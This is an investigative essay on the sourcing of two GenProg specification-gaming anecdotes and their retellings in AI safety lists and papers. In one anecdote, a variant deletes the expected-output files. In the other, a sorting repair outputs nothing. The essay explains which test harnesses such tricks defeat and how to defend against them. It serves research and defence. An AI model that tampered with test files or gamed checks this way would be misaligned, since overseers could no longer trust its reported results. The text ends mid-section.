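Each search was small, with 40 variants and at most ten generations, and usually used five positive tests and one negative test. The main comparison used seven programs, none of them a sorting program: two versions of the dictionary tool look, the text tools uniq and deroff, the measurement converter units, the source-code formatter indent, and the web server nullhttpd. The researchers also wrote the faulty divisor function in C, Haskell and Java and repaired the compiled code of all three.

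The tools that turned assembly code into runnable programs sometimes stalled forever on a variant's altered code, so the researchers put an eight-second limit on that step and on every test. Linux routinely killed variants for corrupting the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps track of its function calls. Some variants ignored the standard signals to stop.

Schulte and colleagues warn that a variant could run arbitrary code because the search had no safety checks. They therefore scored variants in a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. This protected the real computer but didn't by itself protect the files inside the virtual machine. If those files included the tests and their expected outputs, a variant could have reached them.

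The researchers left out two programs, atris (a Tetris game) and flex (a tool for generating text-scanning code), because the test setup "did not sufficiently isolate runaway and ill-behaved variants". This is the closest the paper comes to the deleted-file story. The incident may have happened here, since a variant that deletes test files is ill-behaved, but the researchers don't give an example, and the description also fits a variant that never stops or fills the disk.

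### The earliest record of the deletion

The deletion appears in a later paper, *Automated Repair of Binary and Assembly Programs for Cooperating Embedded Devices*, which Schulte, DiLorenzo, Forrest and Weimer presented in Houston in March 2013. The paper extended the method to finished executable files and to the ARM processors common in phones. Everyone who had worked on the 2010 paper also worked on this one.

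In 2010 they wrote that losing behaviour the tests didn't cover "has not been a problem in practice", but in 2013 they were more cautious. In a passage on limitations, they report that some repairs changed how a function receives its inputs, which an ordinary test suite may not check. They also call sandboxing "crucial", because they had seen assembly variants "subvert the testing framework by deleting key test files". After the deletion, every variant got a perfect score until someone repaired the framework.

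This sentence is the earliest record found of the deleted-file story, five months older than Weimer's slide. It is also the best evidence for the story, because the people who did the work wrote it in a technical paper to warn other researchers, not to entertain. The slide is still the earliest record of the sorting story.

The sentence also shows that the perfect scores of other variants were already in print in March 2013, so they were not a later improvement to the story. Of the two later versions, the 2018 collection includes them and the slide does not. The 2013 wording, "all subsequent variants", is more accurate than the collection's "all of its peers".

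The paper also helps explain why there were so many perfect scores. In its outline of the algorithm, the search scores a whole generation before checking whether to stop, and each generation in these experiments had 1,000 variants. If the file was deleted early in a generation, hundreds of later variants could therefore have received perfect scores.

Schulte and colleagues don't name the program or date the incident. The "key test files" could have been expected outputs, inputs, or scripts. The plural "variants" suggests that the incident happened more than once, though it could also refer to several variants in one run. Schulte and colleagues also don't explain how they noticed, and they don't mention a variant that output nothing. Those details still depend on the slide and the collection.

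It is also unclear whether the deletions happened before the group had a sandbox or despite it. For the 2013 experiments, the group built one from two standard Linux tools: ulimit, which caps the resources a program can use, and chroot, which confines it to one directory and its subdirectories. Chroot would protect test files outside that directory, but a variant with the right permissions could still delete files inside it. The 2013 experiments included atris and flex, so the group had presumably solved the problem that kept those programs out in 2010.

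The sentence is easy to miss because it is near the end of a long paper about phones, in a paragraph on test suites. The notes on Schulte, DiLorenzo and colleagues (2013) in W. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming include the phrase "Sandboxing is crucial" but not the deletion described after it. The contributors to the 2018 collection may have cited the wrong one of two similar papers.

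Schulte next described the work in his doctoral dissertation, *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution* (2014). Chapter 5 retells the 2013 experiments but omits both the passage on limitations and the deleted-file incident. Chapter 6 describes a different arrangement, for repairing the software of a Netgear wireless router. The variants ran in 32 virtual machines, while part of the test code ran outside them, on the server that controlled the search. A variant could damage its own virtual machine, but it normally could not reach the test code on the server.

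### No sign of a score for closeness

Both assembly papers describe scoring a variant by a weighted count of the tests it passed, as GenProg did, whereas the 2018 collection describes a score for closeness to the target output.

Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer (2013) make the point more directly in *Current challenges in automatic software repair*, a survey that appeared online that June. They write that GenProg's fitness function receives only "a binary signal" from each test, which they call crude and possibly misleading. In their example, fixing a bug requires two new commands, one to lock a shared variable and one to unlock it. A patch that adds only the lock contains half the fix, but it will probably make the program freeze and score worse than it would with no patch. They wanted a score that measured how close a program was to passing.

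In a case study, the GenProg researchers had already tried scoring variants partly by whether certain rules about the program's behaviour held while it ran. This worked better than tests alone, but they couldn't make it work for other bugs or programs. Even this score differed from the one described in the collection, which compared the program's output with target text.

The description in the collection is probably a loose account of ordinary pass-or-fail tests. Forrest and Weimer, who co-wrote the survey, had worked on both assembly papers, and in 2013 they wrote that the field still needed graded scores. An unpublished assembly experiment could nonetheless have used one.

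### Looking for the Lincoln Laboratory evaluation

The publications contain no equivalent sentence for the sorting story. The table below covers the assembly papers, the chapter in which Schulte retold that work, and two general accounts of GenProg from the same period.

| Publication | Date | Deleted test files | Lincoln Laboratory's sorting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte and colleagues, first assembly paper | September 2010 | No | No |
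| University of Virginia, report to the Air Force | September 2012 | No | No |
| Schulte and colleagues, paper on embedded devices | March 2013 | Yes, in one sentence | No |
| Le Goues and colleagues, survey | June 2013 | No | No |
| Schulte, dissertation, chapter 5 | 2014 | No | No |

The Air Force report seems a natural place for the evaluation, since Lincoln Laboratory works for the Defense Department. Weimer and Forrest didn't limit the report to work the Air Force had paid for. They included a study funded by the National Science Foundation, in which 154 people judged examples of program documentation. But the report covers only November 2010 to May 2012, and the evaluation may have taken place before or after that. Weimer and Forrest were also unlikely to volunteer, in a final report to a sponsor, that one of GenProg's repairs had made a sorting program useless.

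The survey is slightly stronger evidence. Le Goues and colleagues wanted to show that outsiders had tested automated repair. They mention the hostile testers that DARPA, a US military research agency, had attack ClearView, another repair system, and they cite independent studies of repair by evolution and random change. If they had known of a published Lincoln Laboratory evaluation, they would have had some reason to cite it, though perhaps less if the results were bad.

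The survey does contain the general lesson of the sorting story. The authors write that, in their experience, GenProg with inadequate tests is more likely to remove functions from a program than to open new security holes. Their example is again a nullhttpd variant that ignores all requests, this time because "return null" has replaced the body of a function. This is very close to a sorting program that returns an empty list, but the authors don't connect it with any outside evaluation.

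Le Goues's doctoral dissertation, *Automatic Program Repair Using Genetic Programming* (2013), has separate sections on the repairs of five programs (nullhttpd, openldap, lighttpd, PHP and wu-ftpd) and a longer section on repair quality. No heading in its table of contents refers to Lincoln Laboratory or a sorting program, so it probably doesn't contain a full account of the evaluation. It could still contain a passing remark, like the only record of the deleted files that predates the keynote.

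The deleted-file story suggests that the sorting story's absence from the papers and reports is only weak evidence against it. The Air Force report and the March 2013 paper describe largely the same assembly experiments, with the same success rates for the twelve programs they share out of thirteen, but only the later paper mentions the deletions. The incident may have happened in the six months between them, but it is at least as likely that Weimer and Forrest knew about it in 2012 and saw no reason to include it. Schulte certainly knew about it in 2014 and left it out of his chapter on those experiments.

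The 2010 experiments give an idea of how much researchers leave out. Schulte and colleagues ran 700 assembly searches for the main comparison, 100 for each program, and 462 found no repair. They don't describe any of those failures individually. A search that produced a false repair because of a bad test would have been even easier to discard, since the obvious response was to fix the test and start again.

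The absence of the sorting story from these publications is therefore only weak evidence against Weimer's account, but it means his slide can't be checked against them. If staff at Lincoln Laboratory ran the evaluation, any record of it is most likely to be in the laboratory's own reports or in the files and emails of the people involved.

### A sorting program that GenProg did repair

The group's publications include a faulty sorting program, but it is almost certainly not the one in the story. The March 2013 paper and the Air Force report both include a 72-line program for merge sort, a method that sorts two halves of a list and then combines them. It mishandled lists with repeated values, which does fit the collection's description of a program that "sometimes failed to correctly sort". The 2013 paper also includes a C++ version.

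The similarities end there. The researchers added this program themselves to test a new way of locating faults, and they gave it tests that exercised every statement and branch. They describe an ordinary repair, which made the program always take the second of two courses of action instead of choosing between them. In 100 attempts at each level, the search repaired the program 54 times in C source code, 100 times in assembly code and 84 times in the finished executable. Schulte and colleagues reviewed the repairs in their paper and found no evidence that any had introduced new bugs.

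## What the tests must have looked like for each trick to pass

Nobody has published the tests behind either story, so we have to infer how the tricks passed, using a few short descriptions, GenProg's method of scoring variants, and the usual behavior of comparison tools. For the sorting program, the inference is short and nearly certain. The deleted file is harder because the answer depends on what the test harness did when the expected output was missing, and the surviving accounts suggest different kinds of harness.

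### A check on order and nothing else

According to Weimer's slide, the tests looked only at whether the output was in order. For an output of m numbers, b₁ to bₘ, the check was therefore presumably this:

bᵢ ≤ bᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to m − 1

The check requires each number to be no greater than the next, so it fails only if some neighbouring pair is in the wrong order. An empty output or an output of one number has no pairs to compare, so it passes. Logicians call a condition met in this way vacuously true.

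The test could have passed an empty output without whoever wrote it deciding that it should. The natural way to write the test is a loop that reads the numbers and reports a failure if one is smaller than the number before it. If there are no numbers, the loop never runs, and the script goes straight to its last line, which reports a pass. A program that crashed before printing anything would also pass, unless the script checked how the program had ended.

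The test checks only whether the output is sorted and never compares it with the input. If the input is [3, 1, 2], the right answer, [1, 2, 3], passes, but so do [] and [7]. The test would also need to check that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

| Output for the input [3, 1, 2] | In order | Same length as the input | Same items as the input |
|---|---|---|---|
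| [1, 2, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| [] | Yes | No | No |
| [7] | Yes | No | No |
| [1, 1, 1] | Yes | Yes | No |
| [3, 1, 2] | No | Yes | Yes |

If a test checks both the order and the items, [] and [7] fail and only [1, 2, 3] passes. Checking the order and the length would have caught the empty output but not [1, 1, 1]. Checking only the items would pass a program that printed its input unchanged. The test must also count how many times each item appears, or it would accept [1, 2] as the sorted form of [2, 1, 2].

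GenProg could probably have produced the empty output with one edit. It treats a whole loop as a single statement, so if the program printed its results in a loop, one deletion would remove the output. A real repair can be much harder to find. In *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, Schulte discusses a repair of the group's faulty merge sort that swaps two pieces of C code. Only 2 of the 4,900 possible swaps achieve it. That was a different program, but the figure gives a rough idea of the odds.

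Weak tests also leave far more passing programs for a search to find. Schulte wrote a deliberately weak test suite for bubble sort, another sorting method, that any program would pass if it compiled and ran without crashing. Of the randomly altered variants, 84.8% passed. With ten tests that checked the output, an average of 26.7% of variants passed across four sorting programs. The pass rate for a test that checked only the order of the output would presumably fall somewhere in between.

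The word "always" on Weimer's slide is a small clue to where the edit was. GenProg mostly edits statements that run only in failing tests, and an edit there would have stopped the output for those inputs alone. If the program really printed nothing for any input, the edit was probably in code that every run reached. GenProg seldom edits such code when some tests pass, and in one of the two settings that Le Goues and colleagues used, it never does. Perhaps the faulty program failed every test at the start, which would have made every statement that ran equally likely to be edited.

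Once the program printed nothing, no other edit could change the result of a test that checked the output's order. GenProg's clean-up step would then have removed the other edits, possibly leaving a one-line patch, which would explain how somebody could summarize it in five words.

### Why more inputs would not have been enough

Weimer's remark that more tests yield a better repair can't be right if the added tests only repeat the same check on new inputs. A program that printed nothing would have passed Lincoln Laboratory's check on ten inputs or ten thousand, so the added tests must have checked something else.

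The web server nullhttpd is a misleading comparison here. One added test was enough to preserve its POST function because that test required a correct reply to the new request. With an order check, a new input adds no new requirement, because the check tests only whether the output is sorted, regardless of the input.

The simplest useful addition would be a stored answer for at least one of the failing inputs, and preferably for all of them. Suppose only [3, 1, 2] has a stored answer, and the program already sorts it correctly but fails on lists with repeated values, which are checked only for order. A variant could then pass every test by sorting [3, 1, 2] and printing nothing for the other lists. GenProg is more likely to edit code that runs only in failing tests, which would steer it towards this kind of change.

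### What a harness does when the expected output is missing

In the deleted-file story, the harness probably started the variant and sent its output to a file. The variant would then have deleted the reference output file while running, before the harness tried to compare the two, so it could benefit from the deletion in the same test.

For this to work, the variant had to be able to reach the reference file. Students at the University of Massachusetts used a set-up of that sort for a homework assignment in the autumn of 2013. *Automated Bug Repair* (2013), which Le Goues helped to design, had them repair a simplified version of the bug that froze Microsoft's Zune music players on the last day of 2008. They started GenProg from inside a folder that held the faulty program, a script with 24 tests, and the files of expected output. If the variants also ran there with the students' own permissions,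 any of them could have deleted an expected output without needing to know the path to it. However, the assignment used GenProg for C, not the assembly version, and the instructions don't explain how the script compared outputs.

Once the reference file has been deleted, the test result depends on how the harness compares files. The standard Unix tool for this is diff, which lists the differences and ends with a status number of 0 if the files are the same, 1 if they differ and 2 if something went wrong, such as a missing file. The table shows the result for five plausible harnesses.

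| How the harness compares | Variant prints nothing | Variant prints something |
|---|---|---|
| Runs plain diff and requires status 0 | Fail | Fail |
| Runs diff with the option to treat absent files as empty | Pass | Fail |
| Reads both files as text, ignoring read errors, and checks that the texts are equal | Pass | Fail |
| Runs plain diff and passes the variant if diff lists no differences | Pass | Pass |
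| Adds up a distance over the lines of the expected output | Perfect score | Perfect score |

The first harness is safe against this trick. The second and third treat a missing file as empty text, so it matches the output of a program that prints nothing. The trick works on the fourth because diff sends its error message to a separate channel from its list of differences. A script that checks only the list finds it empty and treats the files as matching.

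The fifth harness gives a graded score. If the expected output has n lines, t₁ to tₙ, and the variant prints o₁, o₂ and so on, the distance is

D = |o₁ − t₁| + |o₂ − t₂| + … + |oₙ − tₙ|

Suppose the expected lines are 1, 2, 3 and the variant prints 3, 1, 2. The distance D is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If the file is missing and the harness treats n as zero, the sum has no terms, so D is zero whatever the variant prints. The order check had the same weakness, because an empty list left no pairs to compare.

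Weimer's two-part fix, "delete trusted-output.txt, output nothing", fits the second and third harnesses, where both parts are necessary. In the fourth and fifth, deleting the file would be enough. In the 2018 account by Lehman and colleagues, the variant's peers also got perfect scores. If those peers were still printing anything, the harness must have been the fourth or fifth. The account describes a score that rewards small differences, which matches the fifth. But the group's papers on assembly code describe a count of passed tests, which makes the fourth at least as likely, since it would have given every later variant full marks without a graded score.

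Broken programs often print nothing, which narrows the gap between the two versions. Schulte and colleagues report that Linux routinely killed assembly variants for memory errors, and a program that dies early may leave its output empty. With the second or third harness, every variant that printed nothing would suddenly have started to pass. That could explain "many" perfect scores, but not the statement in the group's March 2013 paper on embedded devices that all subsequent variants had them, because a later variant that printed the correct answer would have failed under either harness.

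On balance, the last two harnesses fit better, because the March 2013 paper is the best evidence for the story. "Output nothing" may then describe what one variant happened to do, or come from a separate incident.

### Why one deletion changes many scores

GenProg's developers treated a variant's score as depending only on the variant. Schulte and colleagues describe the evaluation of each variant as independent of the others, and Le Goues and colleagues say much the same about the individual tests. That independence holds only if every test starts with the same files. Once a file has been deleted, a variant's score depends partly on what ran before it.

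Suppose a search scores five variants in order, using a single test, and the third variant deletes the reference file. The scores of the first two don't change. The fourth variant prints a wrong answer and the fifth prints nothing. Both pass with the fourth or fifth harness in the table, but only the variant that prints nothing passes with the second or third harness.

Many perfect scores could appear at once only if the search scored a whole generation before checking for success, as in the March 2013 paper, or if several searches used the same files. In 2010, Schulte and colleagues ran separate searches in parallel and stopped at the first success, but they don't record whether the searches shared a copy of the tests. If the searches did share one, a single deletion could have produced false repairs in several of them within moments.

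The variant that deleted the reference files may not have had a perfect score itself. If it deleted them all during its fourth test, the files were still there for its first three, and it could have failed some of those. GenProg for C doesn't rescore a variant that it carries unchanged into the next generation, so a variant that had failed early tests would keep its poor score while its successors got perfect ones. In the 2018 account, though, the variant that deleted the files did get a perfect score, so it probably deleted them all during its first test or deleted the relevant file during each test.

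GenProg's clean-up step discards edits that don't affect any test result. If the harness passed every program once the file was gone, no edit would affect a result, so the clean-up would discard them all and leave the original faulty program. If the harness passed only silent programs, the clean-up would keep the edit that silenced the program and discard the one that deleted the file, because the file was already missing. So the two-part fix on Weimer's slide can't have come from the clean-up unless something restored the file between runs. It is more likely somebody's description of a whole variant, which fits the manual inspection in the 2018 account.

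The damage probably didn't last beyond one search, at least if the group ran its usual sanity check before starting another. With the reference files missing, the original program would have either passed every test or failed tests it used to pass, and either result would have stopped the new search.

### How rearranged instructions could delete a file

The search couldn't write a command to delete a file, since its mutations only copied, removed or moved instructions already in the program. Most likely, the program contained a deletion call and a mutation made it run at the wrong time or on the wrong file.

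Ordinary programs do contain such calls. One example is *flex* (Paxson 1990), a tool for generating text-scanning code that the group used as a test subject. Flex ends its runs in a function called flexend. If an error has occurred and flex has already created its output file, flexend deletes the unfinished file by calling unlink, the Unix function for removing files. In assembly code, the error test is a comparison followed by a jump past the deletion. Removing the jump could be enough to make flex delete its output after successful runs as well.

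Deleting the *expected* output is harder, because unlink needs the file's name. flex gets the name of its own output file from the command line or uses a default, but it wouldn't normally be given the name of the file that holds the correct answer. The harness would have had to supply that name, perhaps by using the same name for two purposes. flex does have the name of its input file, and a misplaced instruction could pass that to unlink instead, but a missing input wouldn't by itself produce a perfect score.

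flex can also destroy the contents of a file without deleting it. It opens its output file in a mode that empties any existing file of the same name. If that file were the reference, even plain diff would then pass a program that printed nothing, because it would be comparing two empty files. Every account of the incident describes a deletion, so this probably isn't what happened, but it is a close relative that a check for missing files would not catch.

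Nothing connects flex with the deleted-file story, and the group may have used a different version of flex. Paxson's code shows only that a program of the kind they were mutating contained code for deleting files. The other possibility is that a variant with a corrupted stack jumped to an unintended place in memory. The jump would still have to reach code that deletes a file, with a suitable file name already in place.

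Either accident would be rare, but the searches ran a great many variants. According to Schulte's dissertation, one repair of flex in assembly code takes an expected 496,255 evaluations, counting failed searches. If one variant in 100,000 deleted an important file, that many evaluations would include about five such deletions.

### Simple defences

Making the reference files read-only isn't enough to protect them on Unix, because permission to delete a file normally depends on the folder that contains it. A program can delete a read-only file from any folder it is allowed to change. The harness has to run the variants under a user account that can't write to the answers' folder, or keep the answers on a separate machine. Le Goues and colleagues mention a virtual machine or similar sandbox only as an option "for full safety", and the answers would have to stay outside the sandbox.

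Making a fresh copy of the reference files for each run stops a deletion from affecting later variants. But if the harness makes the copy before it starts the variant, the variant can still delete that copy and pass its own test. It is safer to add the reference files after the variant has stopped. The harness must then confirm that the variant has stopped, because some of the assembly variants ignored the standard termination signals.

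The simplest defence is to check, in a line or two of code, that the reference file exists and has the expected contents before comparing anything. If the file is missing or its contents are wrong, the harness should halt the search. If it only failed the current variant, every later variant would fail too, including a genuine repair. Schulte's later set-up for router software distinguished three results, Pass, Fail and Error, where Error meant that the program had crashed or ended with an error status. A missing reference file is a fault in the test, so it would have needed its own category.

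Researchers can also rerun the tests on the original faulty program from time to time during a search. Its score should stay the same. If it suddenly passes the test for the bug, something in the harness has changed, and the researchers can detect this without having guessed which file a variant might delete. Rerunning the original wouldn't expose the sorting trick, because the faulty program would still fail the order check even if variants that output nothing passed it.

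## How lists of specification gaming and research papers retold the stories

Explaining how a test could pass a program that deletes the expected answer takes several paragraphs, but most people who retell the story have room for only a sentence. Short versions of both GenProg stories appear in a public spreadsheet of specification gaming examples compiled by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Krakovna (2018) announced the list in *Specification gaming examples in AI* on 2 April 2018, within weeks of the first version of the collection by Lehman and colleagues. She offered it as a resource for AI safety research and discussion.

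### The two entries

An undated copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, none for work after 2021. It has columns for a title, a description, a video or picture, the original authors and source, and the person or publication that supplied the example. Fourteen entries come from the 2018 collection. Krakovna credits it for twelve and cites it as the original source of the other two.

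The GenProg entries are called "Program repair - sorting" and "Program repair - files". In the first, GenProg is repairing a sorting program and makes it output an empty list, which the evaluation metric counts as sorted. In the second, GenProg "learns to delete the target output files" and gets the program to output nothing. Each entry also gives the test and the fix in Weimer's own words, below the description.

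For both entries, Krakovna gives Weimer's keynote as the original source and links to the slides. Her sourcing is better than that of the collection, whose references lead to publications that contain neither story. She credits the collection for both stories and also credits James Koppel for the deleted-file story. Koppel may have told her about the story or the slides, but the spreadsheet has no note on what he contributed.

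The blog Boing Boing reprinted the deleted-file entry with the same wording in 2018, so the entry was on the list by the end of that year. The sorting entry may be just as old, but it wasn't among the handful of examples the blog chose.

### Two accounts joined in one entry

The deleted-file entry combines Weimer's slide with the longer account in the collection. The table traces it phrase by phrase.

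| Phrase in the entry | Weimer's 2013 slide | Lehman and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| "Genetic debugging algorithm GenProg" | Names GenProg | Names GenProg for the sorting program but not for the deletion |
| "target output" | Calls the file "trusted-output.txt" | "ideal target output" |
| "stored in text files" | Two file names ending in .txt | The same four words |
| "learns to" | No equivalent | No equivalent |
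| "delete the target output files" | Deletes one file | One individual "deleted all of the target files" |
| "get the program to output nothing" | "output nothing" | No equivalent |
| "compare youroutput.txt to trustedoutput.txt" | The same, with a hyphen in each file name | No equivalent |
| "delete trusted-output.txt, output nothing" | The same | No equivalent |

Whoever wrote the entry almost certainly copied the quotation from Weimer's slides and didn't rely on the collection alone, because the missing hyphens match the line breaks on the slide. The slide's text is in a narrow column, and in the line about the tests, both file names break just after the hyphen. Software that copies text from a PDF often removes a hyphen at the end of a line, as if it marked a divided word. In the line about the fix, "trusted-output.txt" doesn't break, and the quotation keeps its hyphen.

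The sorting entry also mixes sources. Its description uses the collection's phrase "empty list" and the collection's explanation of why the trick passed, while the quoted fix uses the slide's phrase "empty set".

Putting the original words under a summary is good practice because readers can compare the two. They can see, for example, that the summary mentions several files and the quotation mentions one. But the summary describes a combination found in neither source, in which GenProg deletes several files and the program prints nothing. It also omits the perfect scores of the other variants. That detail made the slide and the collection hard to reconcile, and without it they seem to agree.

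### What "learns to delete" adds

The word "learns" was probably just habit. Much of the list is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and people who work on simulated evolution also use the word loosely. Lehman and colleagues, for example, write elsewhere in the collection of a trick that "digital evolution often learns". But they don't use the word for the deleted file, where it is misleading.

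A population can be said to learn a trick if the trick gives a variant more offspring than its rivals and the offspring inherit it. After a few generations, most of the population has it. The deletion doesn't fit this pattern. According to the March 2013 paper by Schulte and colleagues, every variant tested after the deletion got a perfect score. The variant that deleted the files would therefore have tied in a tournament with any of those later variants, including ones that never touched a file. Selection would not have favoured the edit that caused the deletion, and the scores no longer distinguished good variants from bad ones.

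"Learns" would be fair if the harness had restored the files before each variant ran, because deleting them would then have been an advantage that a variant could pass on. But in that case, variants that left the files alone would have kept failing, which contradicts the 2013 paper.

The present tense also makes a single report sound like a regular finding. Most of the list is in the present tense, not just the GenProg entry, but "GenProg learns to delete the files" reads like a description of what happens whenever somebody runs it. In the collection, one individual deleted the files. The accident may have happened more than once, but no first-hand account describes deletion becoming common in a population.

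The entry also changes what deleted the files. In the collection, a broken program deleted them when it ran. In the entry, GenProg deletes them and then gets the program to output nothing. A reader could easily think that the repair tool looked for the answers, deleted them and then changed the program's output to match. Weimer is partly responsible, since he called the trick "GenProg's fix", but in his description the altered program both deleted the files and output nothing.

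### The rewritten list

A later copy of the list, published by someone else under the heading *Goal Misgeneralisation*, includes examples from 2023. It replaces the free-form descriptions with an intended goal, a behaviour and a misspecified goal. Some of the last entries lack one or more of these, so whoever made the copy may have condensed other entries too, and the exact wording may not be Krakovna's.

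The new format suits the sorting story very well because it makes clear what the test lacked. The intended goal is to debug a program that sorts a list, the misspecified goal is to produce a list in sorted order, and the behaviour is returning an empty list. Both GenProg entries are also now labelled "Genetic algorithm", which makes it harder to mistake GenProg for a learning agent, although the wording "learned to delete the target output file" remains.

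The deleted-file entry matches its cited source less well. It again has one file, as on the slide, and its misspecified goal is to minimise the difference between the program's output and the target file. The entry cites only Weimer's keynote, but the slide mentions a comparison and no score for closeness. The idea of scoring closeness comes from the collection, which the entry no longer credits. The entry also no longer quotes the slide, so readers would have to check the keynote to see that it tells the story without this goal.

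There was also little wrong with the goal, since the researchers wanted a program whose output matched the right answer. The problem was that the program could delete the right answer and the harness would then give it full marks. The same copy of the list describes this kind of problem better in other entries. One is about simulated creatures that swam impossibly fast by twitching, which exploited errors in the simulator. Its misspecified goal is to maximise swimming speed "in a physics simulator", and the quoted words show where the weakness was. The GenProg entry could have done the same with "Match a file that the program can delete".

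### The missing example in work on reward tampering

Deleting the reference file is an example of what AI safety research calls reward tampering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI systems on learned models of what people want, divides reward hacking into reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the rule that assigns reward, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward.

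The sorting story is a case of gaming, because the order check ran as written and accepted an empty output. The deleted-file story is much closer to tampering. A better check would have caught the empty list, but even a perfect comparison is useless if the program can delete one of the files being compared and the harness keeps running.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* cites the 2018 collection as a source of examples of gaming. Its example of tampering is from the video game *Super Mario World*, where a bug lets players run arbitrary code within the game, so an agent could "theoretically" program itself a higher score. The 2018 collection includes a case in which a program actually interfered with its own scoring.

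*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same bug to illustrate tampering with a reward function, which it says people sometimes call wireheading. It labels the *Super Mario* example "partially real". Its "real" example is a 1954 experiment in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. It does not use the story of the deleted reference file, which would have been a real example from software.

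There is a good reason for *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* to leave out the deleted-file story. The paper is about agents that have an incentive to tamper because they seek reward. A GenProg variant doesn't seek anything, and the deletion was an accident that the scoring happened to reward. The story shows that a program under test can damage the mechanism that scores it, but it is poor evidence that a system would do so deliberately. A paper that used it as such evidence would have needed to explain the difference.

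Rudner and Toner (2021) knew both the list and the collection but used neither GenProg story. Their *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, instead describes a boat that circled a harbour collecting points, simulated robots that wiggled up walls, and a tic-tac-toe program that won by crashing its opponents' software. These examples are easier to picture than a test harness. The tic-tac-toe program is also fairly close to the deleted-file story, because it won by breaking something outside the game it was supposed to play.

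In the brief, Rudner and Toner also distinguish what a designer wants, what the designer writes down, and what the system does, which helps separate the two GenProg stories. In the sorting story, the designer wanted a sorted copy of the input, but the test required only that the output be in order, and the program output nothing. In the deleted-file story, the test nearly matched what the designer wanted, but it relied on a file that the program could change.

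### The sorting story in a paper on coding agents

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a benchmark for catching AI coding agents that pass tests without solving the problem. It tells the sorting story in its survey of earlier work. In its version, Weimer noticed that GenProg, "tasked with sorting a list", returned an empty one because the verifier checked only whether the output was sorted. The paper cites Weimer's 2013 slides for the story and the 2012 journal paper by Le Goues and colleagues for GenProg itself.

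The table compares their version with the two copies of the list.

| Detail of the sorting story | *Specification Gaming Examples* | *Goal Misgeneralisation* | Gabor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg's task | Repair a sorting program | Debug a program that sorts a list | Sort a list |
| Who tested or noticed | Not given | Not given | Weimer noticed |
| What the test checked | Sorted order | Sorted order | Sorted order |
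| Result | Program outputs an empty list | Program outputs an empty list | GenProg returned an empty list |
| Effect of more tests | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Original source cited | Weimer's slides | Weimer's keynote, by title | Weimer's slides |
| Is the account in that source? | Yes | Yes | The test and the empty output are, but not the task or who noticed |

The change of task is the most serious error. GenProg edited a faulty sorting program rather than sorting lists itself, and the edited program printed nothing. A system that returns an empty list when asked to sort one gives a single wrong answer, but GenProg's patch would have given the wrong answer for almost every list. The new version also makes GenProg look more like the coding agents that Gabor and colleagues study, which receive a programming problem and write a solution. I doubt they intended this, but it makes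 the story seem a closer precedent than it is.

The retelling omits Lincoln Laboratory, although two of the three authors work at MIT, which runs it. The omission alone would have done little harm, but Gabor and colleagues instead credit Weimer with noticing the result, and his slide doesn't support that.

Gabor and colleagues also suggest that this was "perhaps the first recorded instance" of reward hacking in a programming setting. It wasn't the first even for GenProg. Weimer's slides put the nullhttpd repair before it, under "GenProg Day 1", and Schulte and colleagues had reported the deleted test files before he gave the talk. Krakovna's list, which Gabor and colleagues cite a few lines later, includes an older candidate, Robert Feldt's work on braking aircraft, published in 1998. It's debatable whether that counts as a programming setting, and they did qualify their claim with "perhaps".

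### Compression and distortion

A short version has to leave things out. This is harmless as long as everything that remains is true, but it distorts the story if readers come away believing something the source doesn't support.

By that standard, most of the changes to the sorting story merely shorten it. Replacing "empty set" with "empty list" makes no important difference. The list omits Lincoln Laboratory, which hides the possibility that the story is second-hand, but the story's point about tests doesn't depend on who ran them. Leaving out Weimer's remark that more tests yield a better repair matters more, because someone might use the story to argue that such loopholes are hard to close. But he gave no details of a second attempt, so there was little to report.

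The phrases "tasked with sorting a list" and "learns to delete" both misstate how GenProg works, and accurate wording would not have been longer.

Krakovna's catalogue collects dozens of examples from many fields, and its short entries can be defended on the grounds that it is an index. Each entry has a source, so a reader who needs the details can follow the link. Some uses of the catalogue hardly depend on those details. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) claims that nearly everyone who works with simulated evolution has seen an intuitive score produce undesirable behaviour, and mentions the wealth of funny anecdotes as a main inspiration for the 2018 collection. The first claim would still hold if several of the anecdotes were slightly wrong.

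The defence is weaker when someone uses a single entry to show what a particular system did. The link leads to a few lines on a slide, from which a reader can confirm the trick but not notice that they have misunderstood GenProg. Gabor and colleagues cite the slides directly, with an access date of 27 October 2025, and still got the task wrong. A reader who starts from the later copy of the list is worse off, because its GenProg entries don't mention the collection that contains the longer account.

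The deleted-file story can be told accurately without taking more space. The older copy of the list describes it in 31 words, and this description takes 26: "In a version of GenProg for assembly code, one altered program deleted the files of expected output, after which every program tested got a perfect score." It identifies the right actor, doesn't mention learning, and keeps the effect on the other variants. A link to the March 2013 paper, which neither copy of the list cites, would help even more.

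The people behind the collection and the list have since become stricter about sourcing. Lehman and Krakovna both co-wrote a sequel to the collection, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which contains 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. Scientists recounted 16 of them first-hand for the paper, and the rest come from interviews, publications and other public accounts by the researchers involved. Dharna and colleagues contacted some of those researchers for clarification or new details. The paper puts the researchers' own words in block quotations, so readers can tell them from the editors' summaries, and lists a source for every anecdote.

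## How a popular book, the press and Wikipedia retold the stories

Several popular versions of the GenProg stories go back to Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who runs the humorous blog AI Weirdness. Shane told both stories in a 2018 post and repeated the sorting story in a 2019 interview about her new book. Wikipedia's editors credit the sorting story to the book. In her versions of that story, an algorithm deletes the list rather than returning it empty.

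### Shane's blog post

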